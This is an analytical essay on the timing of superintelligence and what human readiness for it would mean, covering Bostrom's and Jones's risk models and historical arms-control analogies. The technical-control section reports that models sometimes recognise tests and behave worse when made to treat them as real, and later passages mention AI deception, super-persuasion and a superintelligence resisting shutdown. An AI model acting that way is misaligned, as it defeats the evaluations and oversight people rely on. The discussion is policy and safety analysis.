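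The more superintelligence would improve people's lives, the earlier they should launch it, but only up to a point. Even somebody who expects paradise should wait as long as safety research raises the chance of reaching it faster than death and impatience reduce its value. With 3% discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, nobody should launch at a risk above about 34%, however good the result. Discounting makes people more willing to wait for safety when the reward is mainly extra centuries of life, because they care less about those years. A large improvement in life reverses this effect, since impatient people want it soon.

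People may also refuse to risk the life they have for a much longer one. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them. He models this by making the value of x discounted years proportional to x^0.74, an exponent typical of health economics. That research covered ordinary lifespans, so applying it to a gamble over centuries of life is a large extrapolation. People who would refuse even a very favourable version of the coin flip are much more cautious than his model implies.

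The starting risk matters more than any of these adjustments. Someone who puts this risk at 50% should want to wait about seven to eleven years, depending on which of the four sets of assumptions they use, even if they give no weight to future generations. Bostrom recommends not fixating on the numbers. In his later models, safety progress speeds up once the finished system exists, and a short pause at that stage is usually best.

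### The old, the young and the badly off

Individuals differ widely from the average. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch at any risk below about 48%, while someone with 60 years left who faces a starting risk of 20% should wait about four years for it to fall. The real difference is even greater, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a launch, and so would gain almost no safety from a launch until middle age.

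Many moral theories give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours building superintelligent AI sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

One objection is that a person who reaches seventy or so has had a full life, and further years add little. If so, the old would gain less from success, while the young would risk losing the normal lifespan they have not yet had, so it would be best to wait significantly longer. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study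 is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it cannot show how much anyone would value life after 800 years.

### Wealth justifies less risk than longer life

Bostrom's results depend on longer life, but people also hope that AI will make them rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction faster economic growth could justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he chose for illustration. People should stop using it when another year of growth is no longer worth the danger. They reach that point when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is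 about 6.

How long people should keep using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Under a more cautious assumption common in economics, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start under either assumption, because the ratio at which to stop falls to 5 and they have already passed it.

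In Jones's second model the whole danger comes at once, like transition risk. Under the same cautious assumption, growth of 10% a year justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1%, since people who already have plenty gain little from more. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, growth of 10% justifies a risk of up to 29%. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", because both change a person's chance of staying alive. The case for taking risks is therefore much weaker if AI brings material abundance without medical breakthroughs.

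Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones reduces the discount rate almost to nothing, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect health, but rises to 91% if AI halves the death rate. In a simple example, he supposes that the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans would then double the population, so someone who adds up everyone's happiness would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Jones is comparing a launch now with no launch ever, so this need not contradict the impersonal rule of launching at a risk of about 0.9%. He notes that it may be better to delay while the risk can still be lowered.

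*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include ordinary growth without AI and the option of pausing. After finding an error in the code for the pauses, Houlden reported in August 2025 that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

People who count only the living also have strong reasons to pay for safety. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that valuing lives this way justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

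In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They say an argument from the vast number of future people would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments cannot impose.

Existing people would also gain far more from faster safety research than from choosing the launch date perfectly, according to Bostrom's timing formula. If transition risk fell by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait in the running example would be 2.6 years and the risk at launch would be 3.4%. Existing people could then expect to live about 1,270 more years, instead of 1,121.

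### Whose interests and which wishes count

The most obvious objection is that future people matter. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom left them out, since Bostrom's earlier work helped establish longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. He complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless policy by pointing to the paper's stated limits, while its calculations still encourage people to hurry. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and putting off the one that includes future generations.

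Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, and he thinks it is useful to study the parts one at a time. This is a normal way to do philosophy, and the impersonal models leave out just as much when they ignore everyone who dies during the wait. Still, a result about one part of ethics cannot support a policy until someone decides how much weight that part should have.

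Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Under the simple launch-or-never test, people in 1500 with 40 years left to live should have accepted a 90% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. If they had, probably nobody alive today would have existed. Under the timing model, they should have waited if waiting made the gamble safer, and gone ahead otherwise.

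One reader raised a separate objection to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. The reader pointed out that the simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first is worse if future generations matter at all, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

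Bostrom answered that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises up to that point, and it ignores how people share the gains and losses. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology continue, even if the expected results are equal. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. These are fair answers about the 97%, but the reader's comparison also applies to the timing model, which treats a launch at 18.6% risk as equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for certain. Jones acknowledges the same problem in his own work, where a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse for an individual than a plague that kills a tenth of the population, though many people feel that extinction is worse.

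Other commenters objected that the outcome could be worse than death if, for example, a few powerful people used superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad for existing people as a successful one is good, the best wait in the basic model would grow from eight months to about seven years. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment.

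Even people who think only of the living may want more than long and pleasant lives. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not accept even 1%. He cites no survey, and seriously ill people do accept dangerous operations. But he is right that we cannot learn what people want by calculating life expectancy, and that overriding their wishes to lengthen their lives would be paternalistic.

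One commenter listed wishes that the calculation leaves out, including that one's children have happy lives, that the world not end, and that one live in a world one can understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes. He wrote that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and his paper suggests that the two roughly cancel. He thought AI could help people understand the world, much of which already mystifies them. He said the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of existential risk. But existing people hold this wish, and a launch that ended humanity would frustrate it, so leaving it out is a real gap in the calculation. The balance between children and parents also covers only relatives who are already alive, so it omits a couple's hopes for grandchildren not yet born.

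One reader of the paper praised Bostrom for taking seriously the billions of people, including readers' own parents, who could die if a pause delayed new medicine. This reader granted that his own case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender argued that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Birth rates are falling, politics is mostly about the living, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that, when asked most plainly, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad".

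This evidence shows that few people give future generations the enormous weight that some longtermists do, but it is much weaker evidence that people give them no weight at all. A couple who want no children may still be horrified by the idea of humanity ending, and governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead.

Even modest concern for the future changes the answer greatly. In Bostrom's basic model, if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then fall from 18.6% to about 6.5%.

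## What it would mean for humanity to be ready

In the timing models, humanity is ready to launch superintelligence once transition risk has fallen far enough, for example to 0.9% on the impersonal view if background risk is 0.1% a year. But nobody can measure transition risk directly, so decision-makers would rely on things they can observe, such as test results, laws, inspections and opinion polls. They disagree about which of these matter.

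Most definitions of readiness combine three abilities. *Technical control* means making an AI system behave as its builders intend. *Institutional capacity* means that governments, companies and international bodies can make rules for AI and enforce them in time. *Collective wisdom* means choosing sensible goals and noticing mistakes. A world government that could switch off any computer on Earth would have plenty of institutional capacity, but it might lack the wisdom to use it well.

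A definition of readiness is useful only if humanity could either meet it or fail it. An impossible standard amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, while one that anything would satisfy gives no protection.

### Scientific consensus and public support

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signers included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI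 pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute has since counted about 134,000 signatures.

The signers interpret it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Which of them is right depends on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions.

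Nobody could build superintelligence safely if "safely" meant without any risk. In the timing models, transition risk falls towards zero without reaching it, so anyone who insisted on zero would wait forever while background risk added up. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, avoids this problem by asking only that the risk of everyone dying be very low, "not zero".

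Consensus could also be impossible to reach if a few dissenters could block it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind about AI. But it might be too easy to reach if most of the scientists consulted worked for the companies that wanted to launch. A condition that people could check might allow a launch only if nine in ten independent researchers in a survey put the transition risk below 1%. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

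To gauge public support, the institute cites a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported today's unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since someone can want regulation, or have no opinion, without objecting to a race. The poll also covers only one country, and the Statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong.

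Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that advanced AI might become a "super-persuader", able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. A developer could then pass the public-support test at will, so even a large majority in favour of superintelligence would be very weak evidence of real consent. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person giving it has a qualified AI adviser of their own. A simpler precaution would be to ask the public before such systems exist.

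According to Mowshowitz, former White House staffer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". People can agree on a principle more easily than on an authority to enforce it worldwide. This is a fair criticism of the Statement as a policy, since it names no enforcer, but it does not show that the Statement's two conditions are the wrong ones.

### Technical control

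Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should build superintelligence someday, though they are sometimes taken to oppose it altogether. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an essay on their book's website, they write that this should happen after "taking the time to massively improve our understanding first". They consider it dystopian to lock civilization into 21st-century human values forever. But they say that rushing ahead, which may be a great way to develop most technologies, won't work for one where there is no second chance.

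Their condition is hard to apply because someone can always ask for more understanding. It would be easier to tell whether the condition had been met if it were based on something researchers must be able to do, such as predict how a new system will behave in situations it has never encountered.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on AI well before superintelligence. He wants to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means highly autonomous AI that at least matches human experts across most tasks. Humanity could still decide to go further, he writes, "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue".

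Yet Aguirre doubts that anyone could give such guarantees. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the fern could not follow what the company was doing. If this is right, his condition amounts to a permanent ban. He allows one possible exception in a footnote, hoping that a very different kind of AI, carefully constructed, might have mathematically provable safety properties. For him, as for Yudkowsky and Soares, getting ready probably means giving up current methods of building AI.

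Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks present methods may be good enough. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects both the idea that AI cannot turn on people and the idea that it inevitably will. He wants developers to train models on a written set of principles, look inside them for signs of deception, monitor them in use and publish what goes wrong. His goal for 2026 was a model that "almost never" goes against the spirit of its principles.

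An AI that almost never goes badly wrong might still not be safe enough. Amodei imagines 50 million copies of a very capable AI working at once. If one in a million went badly wrong, fifty would, and he accepts that even a small fraction could be dangerous where attack is easier than defence. The failures might also be correlated, because copies of one model share its faults and companies use similar training methods.

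Tests before release are weak evidence of control, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it would treat a test as real use, it behaved worse. Agreement among several independent methods would be better evidence. Researchers could also record a prediction of how a model will act in an unfamiliar setting and then check it, or hide a fault in a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it.

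Failing such tests would show that developers lack control, but passing them would show control only over the systems tested. Amodei expects hidden faults to be especially likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will then have many new ways to act and to conceal what it does.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have turned part of this into a procedure. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a person with ordinary scientific training to make a biological weapon. Each company sets a threshold for each capability and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or tighter security against theft.

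These frameworks are the most concrete definitions of readiness in use, and a model can fail them. But they cover only whether one company is ready for its next model, and the world could be unready even if every company followed its own rules. The company also writes the standard, runs many of the tests and decides the result. If it can raise a threshold whenever a model is about to cross it, it will always meet the standard. A fixed threshold and an outside judge would largely solve this problem.

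### Institutional capacity

The world might be unable to cope even with an AI that obeys its owners perfectly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led its report on Amodei's essay with this worry. Amodei finds it "deeply unclear" whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield" such power. He asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. The country might be hostile, terrorists might hire its citizens, or a dictator might use it to rule the world. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or change life too quickly for people to adapt.

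Amodei notes that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Developers who take their time may fall behind authoritarian states, and surveillance strict enough to stop a bioterrorist could support a tyranny. So an institution that can handle each danger separately might still be unready to handle them all together.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add AI propaganda, legal rights for digital minds and the ownership of resources in space to the list. They expect these challenges to arrive while AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. To show how little time this would leave for decisions, they imagine the last hundred years with the same inventions but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

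Institutions have schedules that are hard to speed up. In 2020 a key American meeting about authorizing the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least fifteen days' public notice. If technology moved ten times faster, a month's delay would matter about as much as a ten-month delay does now.

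MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparations that anyone could check. Governments could let civil servants who work on sensitive matters use the best AI, and train them before a crisis. Countries could agree in advance on a sign that the burst of progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not demand full preparedness, which is impossible because some challenges will be unforeseen. They describe ways to be better prepared but set no threshold for when to launch.

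Bostrom and colleagues deliberately avoid setting a threshold for readiness too. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who start from different values. Someone who already cares about sharing wealth, for instance, should especially care that nobody ends up with nothing, because a very rich state might be able to give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income. Their criteria also include safety research, a share of the benefits for everybody exposed to the risk, and protection for any AI systems that can suffer. People can use these criteria to compare two plans, but even the better plan might be too dangerous.

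One of Bostrom and colleagues' criteria is that the world can make decisions and impose them globally at great speed or, failing that, slow AI down until ordinary decision-making can keep up. A world that could enforce a pause would therefore meet part of the standard for readiness. If a pause is impossible because governments can't cooperate, there is also reason to doubt that they could manage a launch.

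Aguirre thinks no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting attack. Other countries would see an uncontrolled system as a threat to everyone, and a controlled one as a threat to its owner's rivals. He allows that AGI might go well if it were built carefully, "governed by mutual agreement of many stakeholders", and prevented from becoming superintelligence. Some people have proposed an international AGI laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, but no such laboratory exists.

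For lesser dangers, Aguirre suggests that society is not ready if AI would make a harm possible on a new scale, someone would benefit from causing it, and existing institutions would not prevent it. The last condition takes judgement to assess. Aguirre cites a decline in Americans' trust in public institutions, but he accepts that distrust does not prove that an institution works badly.

Drills would be better evidence of readiness. Inspectors could search for a data centre that a government had deliberately left off its declaration. A regulator could order a company to shut down a model and time how long it took. Past cases where an authority halted a dangerous project against its owner's wishes would be even more convincing.

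The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is that "the world is ready when it comes". Companies would reveal everything about their systems except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rodriguez and Cox describe the intervening decade as a time for solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible.

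Reversibility is a more useful standard for readiness than a date, because 2040 will arrive whether or not anyone has prepared. People can try something before they fully understand it if they are able to stop, and they can practise stopping. This standard has a limit, however, because a superintelligence that could resist a shutdown would make the launch irreversible.

### Collective wisdom

Ord's *The Precipice* contains the best-known complaint that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. In a passage reprinted in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he writes that humanity lacks "the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes it could never recover from, and that it must become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". In a conversation published by the Los Angeles Review of Books, he adds that power has grown exponentially for centuries and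 wisdom has not kept up.

Ord was describing what humanity needs to survive, not setting a condition for launching AI. As a condition, it would defeat the purpose of the survival argument, because a society that never endangers itself has already reached existential security, with a background risk that is low and stays low. Humanity would be ready for superintelligence only when it no longer needed superintelligence for protection. It might still want the other benefits, but it could wait a very long time for them.

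Ord treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices, such as patience or recklessness. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, examines whether this makes sense. He argues that a group can have traits its members lack. Individual scientists are biased and make errors, but science has procedures that gradually weed these out. Sandberg doubts that humanity is yet united enough to count as a fully autonomous agent, since no authority stands above the states. Humanity has acted together at times, as with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

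He also thinks the reasons behind good behaviour matter. A totalitarian state and a world where everyone fears nuclear retaliation can both be peaceful, but neither has the virtue of settling conflicts without violence. This is relevant to readiness because a country that kept the peace out of fear of retaliation may stop when a new weapon removes that fear.

Sandberg provisionally defines a civilizational virtue as an acquired trait that "produces good outcomes or is good in itself". If good outcomes were the only evidence, people could learn that humanity was wise enough for superintelligence only by surviving it. Amodei's essay raises the same problem because it describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" that will test humanity's maturity, and the results of that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the AI.

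Bostrom and colleagues define wisdom as "the ability to reliably get the most important things at least approximately right", which includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and giving up a plan that is badly mistaken. Wisdom is the hardest of the three parts of readiness to observe, but some signs of it are visible in advance. Leaders could publish forecasts and track their accuracy. Historians could check how long governments kept policies after the evidence had turned against them, and budgets show whether a society pays for protection against disasters that have not yet happened. None of these would measure wisdom precisely, and a country that manages pensions well might still handle pathogens badly.

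### Learning by using AI

Some people expect society to become ready for AI only by living with it. In an interview with Wiblin, Ball says that government in a democracy "is sort of meant to be reactive", because it should respond to needs the public already feels. He holds this view even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat.

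OpenAI has long defended releasing more capable models gradually on similar grounds, arguing that users discover faults that laboratories miss and that lawmakers can write better rules for a product they have seen. Amodei takes a similar approach to regulation, favouring laws that make companies disclose problems, followed by stricter and more specific rules if the evidence justifies them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add an argument for speeding up AI development at first. If researchers made more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would be left for AI to make in a sudden burst later. The change would start earlier but happen more gradually, and people would have good AI advice before they faced the hardest decisions.

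People can learn to make cars and medicines safer by using them, because a mistake harms only some people and the survivors can correct it. This works for superintelligence only if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones and people can recover from every failure. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people could recover from a failure at the last step, when AI becomes superintelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even recoverable problems may come faster than people can learn from them.

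This view doesn't test readiness if every release counts as preparation, because society would then always be ready for the next one. A stricter version would allow a more capable system only after governments and companies had fixed the serious problems caused by the last. They could fail that test, so applying it would sometimes mean stopping.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Who must be ready | For what | Evidence | Who judges |
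|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus, strong public support | Scientists and the public, by an unspecified method |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI researchers | Building superintelligence | Far better understanding | Unspecified |
| Aguirre | Developers and governments | Going beyond the limits on AGI | Strong safety guarantees, global dialogue | Many stakeholders, by agreement |
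| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Governments, companies and the public | A century of change in a decade | Laws, agreements and tools already in place | Unspecified |
| Amodei | Companies, governments and society | AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners | Reliable models, published problems, suitable laws | Companies at first, then lawmakers |
| Ord | Humanity as a whole | All existential risks | Risk that is low and stays low | Unspecified |
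| Bostrom and colleagues | Whoever governs the transition | The transition to superintelligence | Safety, shared benefits, wise and timely decisions | Each person or government, by its own values |
| AI Futures Project | Companies and major powers | Superintelligence in 2040 | Alignment solved, power spread, process reversible | Outside experts and treaty partners |
| Company safety frameworks | One company | Its next model | Capability tests and safeguards | Mostly the company |
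| Gradual deployment | Users, companies and governments | The next, more capable system | Problems with earlier systems fixed | Voters, customers and lawmakers |

Most of these definitions are weakest in the last column. Two people could agree on every condition and still disagree about whether to launch, because nobody has settled whose assessment counts.

They could also disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under the Statement, development stops unless supporters of development can show that it is safe. Amodei would support much stronger government action only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", so under his rule development continues while the evidence is unclear. Much of the dispute about readiness is about which side has to prove its case.

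### Ready compared with what

A medical student may be ready to deliver a baby in a stuck lift, but not in a maternity ward with a midwife in the next room. The student is equally skilled in both places, but in the ward the midwife can deliver the baby instead.

The timing formula gives the same result for superintelligence. Suppose that transition risk is 5% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year. If background risk is 0.1% a year, the highest transition risk worth accepting is 0.9%, so humanity should wait. If background risk is 1% a year, that limit rises to 8.7% and humanity should launch at once, even if the AI and the institutions are the same as in the first case.

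The relative standard has the odd consequence that humanity can become "ready" by getting worse at safety research, because it then has less to gain from waiting. If background risk is still 0.1% but safety research lowers transition risk by only 1% a year, the limit rises to 9%, and a launch with a 5% risk becomes acceptable. A launch can therefore be the best option available even when people are badly prepared for it.

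If one developer waits, another may launch a superintelligent AI first. Amodei considers stopping or greatly slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. He thinks democracies could gain a few years by denying those countries advanced chips, and could use that lead to build more carefully. On this view, humanity should prepare during development rather than stop because it is not ready.

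A developer can sometimes justify launching a superintelligent AI on the grounds that a rival would otherwise launch a more dangerous one. If launching at a 10% risk would prevent a rival from launching at 30%, humanity would have a better chance with the first developer. But if an agreement could hold both back for ten years while safety improvements cut the risk by 10% a year, the first developer's risk would drop to about 3.5%. Whether the 10% launch is justified depends on whether such an agreement is impossible, and a developer who wants to launch is a poor judge of that. Each competitor can also believe that the others are more reckless, in which case all of them would consider their own launch justified.

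### What national AI readiness indexes measure

Several organizations rank countries by "AI readiness", which has little to do with readiness for superintelligent AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and scores their digital infrastructure, workforce skills, capacity for innovation, and regulation. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, developed its Government AI Readiness Index to assess how well governments could use AI in public services.

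These indexes mostly measure how easily a country can adopt AI and profit from it. That is useful to a finance minister, and it overlaps slightly with institutional capacity, since MacAskill and Moorhouse also want civil servants to be able to use good AI. But a country could score well by connecting AI to its hospitals, courts and power grid as quickly as possible, which might leave it more exposed if the AI failed or turned against its users.

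A ranking also always puts some country first, even if none is prepared. And national scores do not measure humanity's readiness, because a single badly controlled superintelligence could kill people in the best-prepared country as easily as in the worst-prepared one.

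## What the record of institutions shows

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness and Britain second. Covid-19 appeared about two months later, and both countries had more deaths per capita than most other rich countries. The index mainly counted plans, laws and laboratories, and could not measure whether leaders would use them. Institutions' past actions are better evidence of readiness.

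People can also misuse that evidence by picking the cases that suit them. A pessimist can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an optimist can cite the recovery of the ozone layer. A handful of cases cannot give a success rate, and the record is missing both successes and failures, because disasters that good rules prevented leave little trace and governments hide their treaty violations. Asking why some efforts worked is more useful. Four conditions seem to have helped: people could see the harm, few actors had to agree, a cheap substitute existed, and outsiders could check who was complying.

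### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is part of the reason. Arsenals kept growing for another eighteen years, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986, but have since fallen to about 12,000. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in less than four years, while each side's inspectors watched the other.

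Nuclear arms control has also had substantial failures. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and China has nearly doubled its arsenal since 2020. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was failing well before it expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The remaining warheads could cause a nuclear winter, and past near misses suggest that luck helped prevent nuclear war.

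Arms control got as far as it did partly because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Inspectors also know what to look for, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large plant can make. Satellites can count missile silos. Many countries that could have built a bomb accepted an ally's protection instead.

Advanced AI has a similar bottleneck for now. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, most of them from one Taiwanese manufacturer, in data centres that satellites can see. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and measurements of its abilities are often badly wrong. An inspector who counts chips learns how much computing power a country has, but very little about what it is training. A thief who steals a model, unlike one who steals a warhead, can also make more copies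 and run them on any large enough set of computers.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined it, but it gives nobody the power to inspect a laboratory. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme even though it was one of the three official custodians of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing the treaty, it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organization within the programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale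 of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

From 1995 to 2001, diplomats drafted inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The convention has a permanent staff of about four, and Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that its budget was smaller than an average McDonald's restaurant's. The equivalent organization for chemical weapons employs about 500 people, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that its members had declared. Inspections do not guarantee compliance, however, since Syria used nerve gas even after joining.

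Defenders of the Biological Weapons Convention can reply that no government now admits to having biological weapons, so the stigma probably has some effect. But President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. This suggests that countries give up such weapons most readily when they have little use for them, and few governments or companies think they have little use for AI.

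AI is also dual-use, like biology, since the chips that train a medical model can also train one to break into computers. Biopreparat is a warning about secret AI projects. Such a project could need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, and so have fewer potential defectors, though its electricity use would be harder to hide.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. At first they agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough. They tightened the targets in 1990 and 1992, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and eventually every country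 joined. Governments have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covers. According to a UN assessment, the ozone layer should recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Cheap substitutes helped a great deal in regulating CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had resisted regulation for years, but it could sell the replacements to the same customers. Narrower AI tools might similarly replace superintelligence for someone who wants new medicines, but they would not satisfy a government or company that wants it for the power it brings.

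Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell quickly after the authorities there acted. Ozone damage builds up slowly, so the treaty survived about six years of undetected cheating, and a weak first agreement was tolerable. Neither undetected cheating nor a weak first agreement would be safe if one hidden AI project could cause an irreversible disaster within months.

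### Smallpox and Covid-19

Smallpox still infected ten to fifteen million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it in 1967. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Although this was the middle of the Cold War, an American led the campaign, and the Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication, donated over a billion doses of vaccine.

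Features of the smallpox virus made eradication possible. It infects only humans, causes an easily recognized rash, and rarely spreads before the patient is ill. One dose of a cheap vaccine protects for years, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around the patient. Yet the Soviet Union was also secretly producing smallpox as a weapon.

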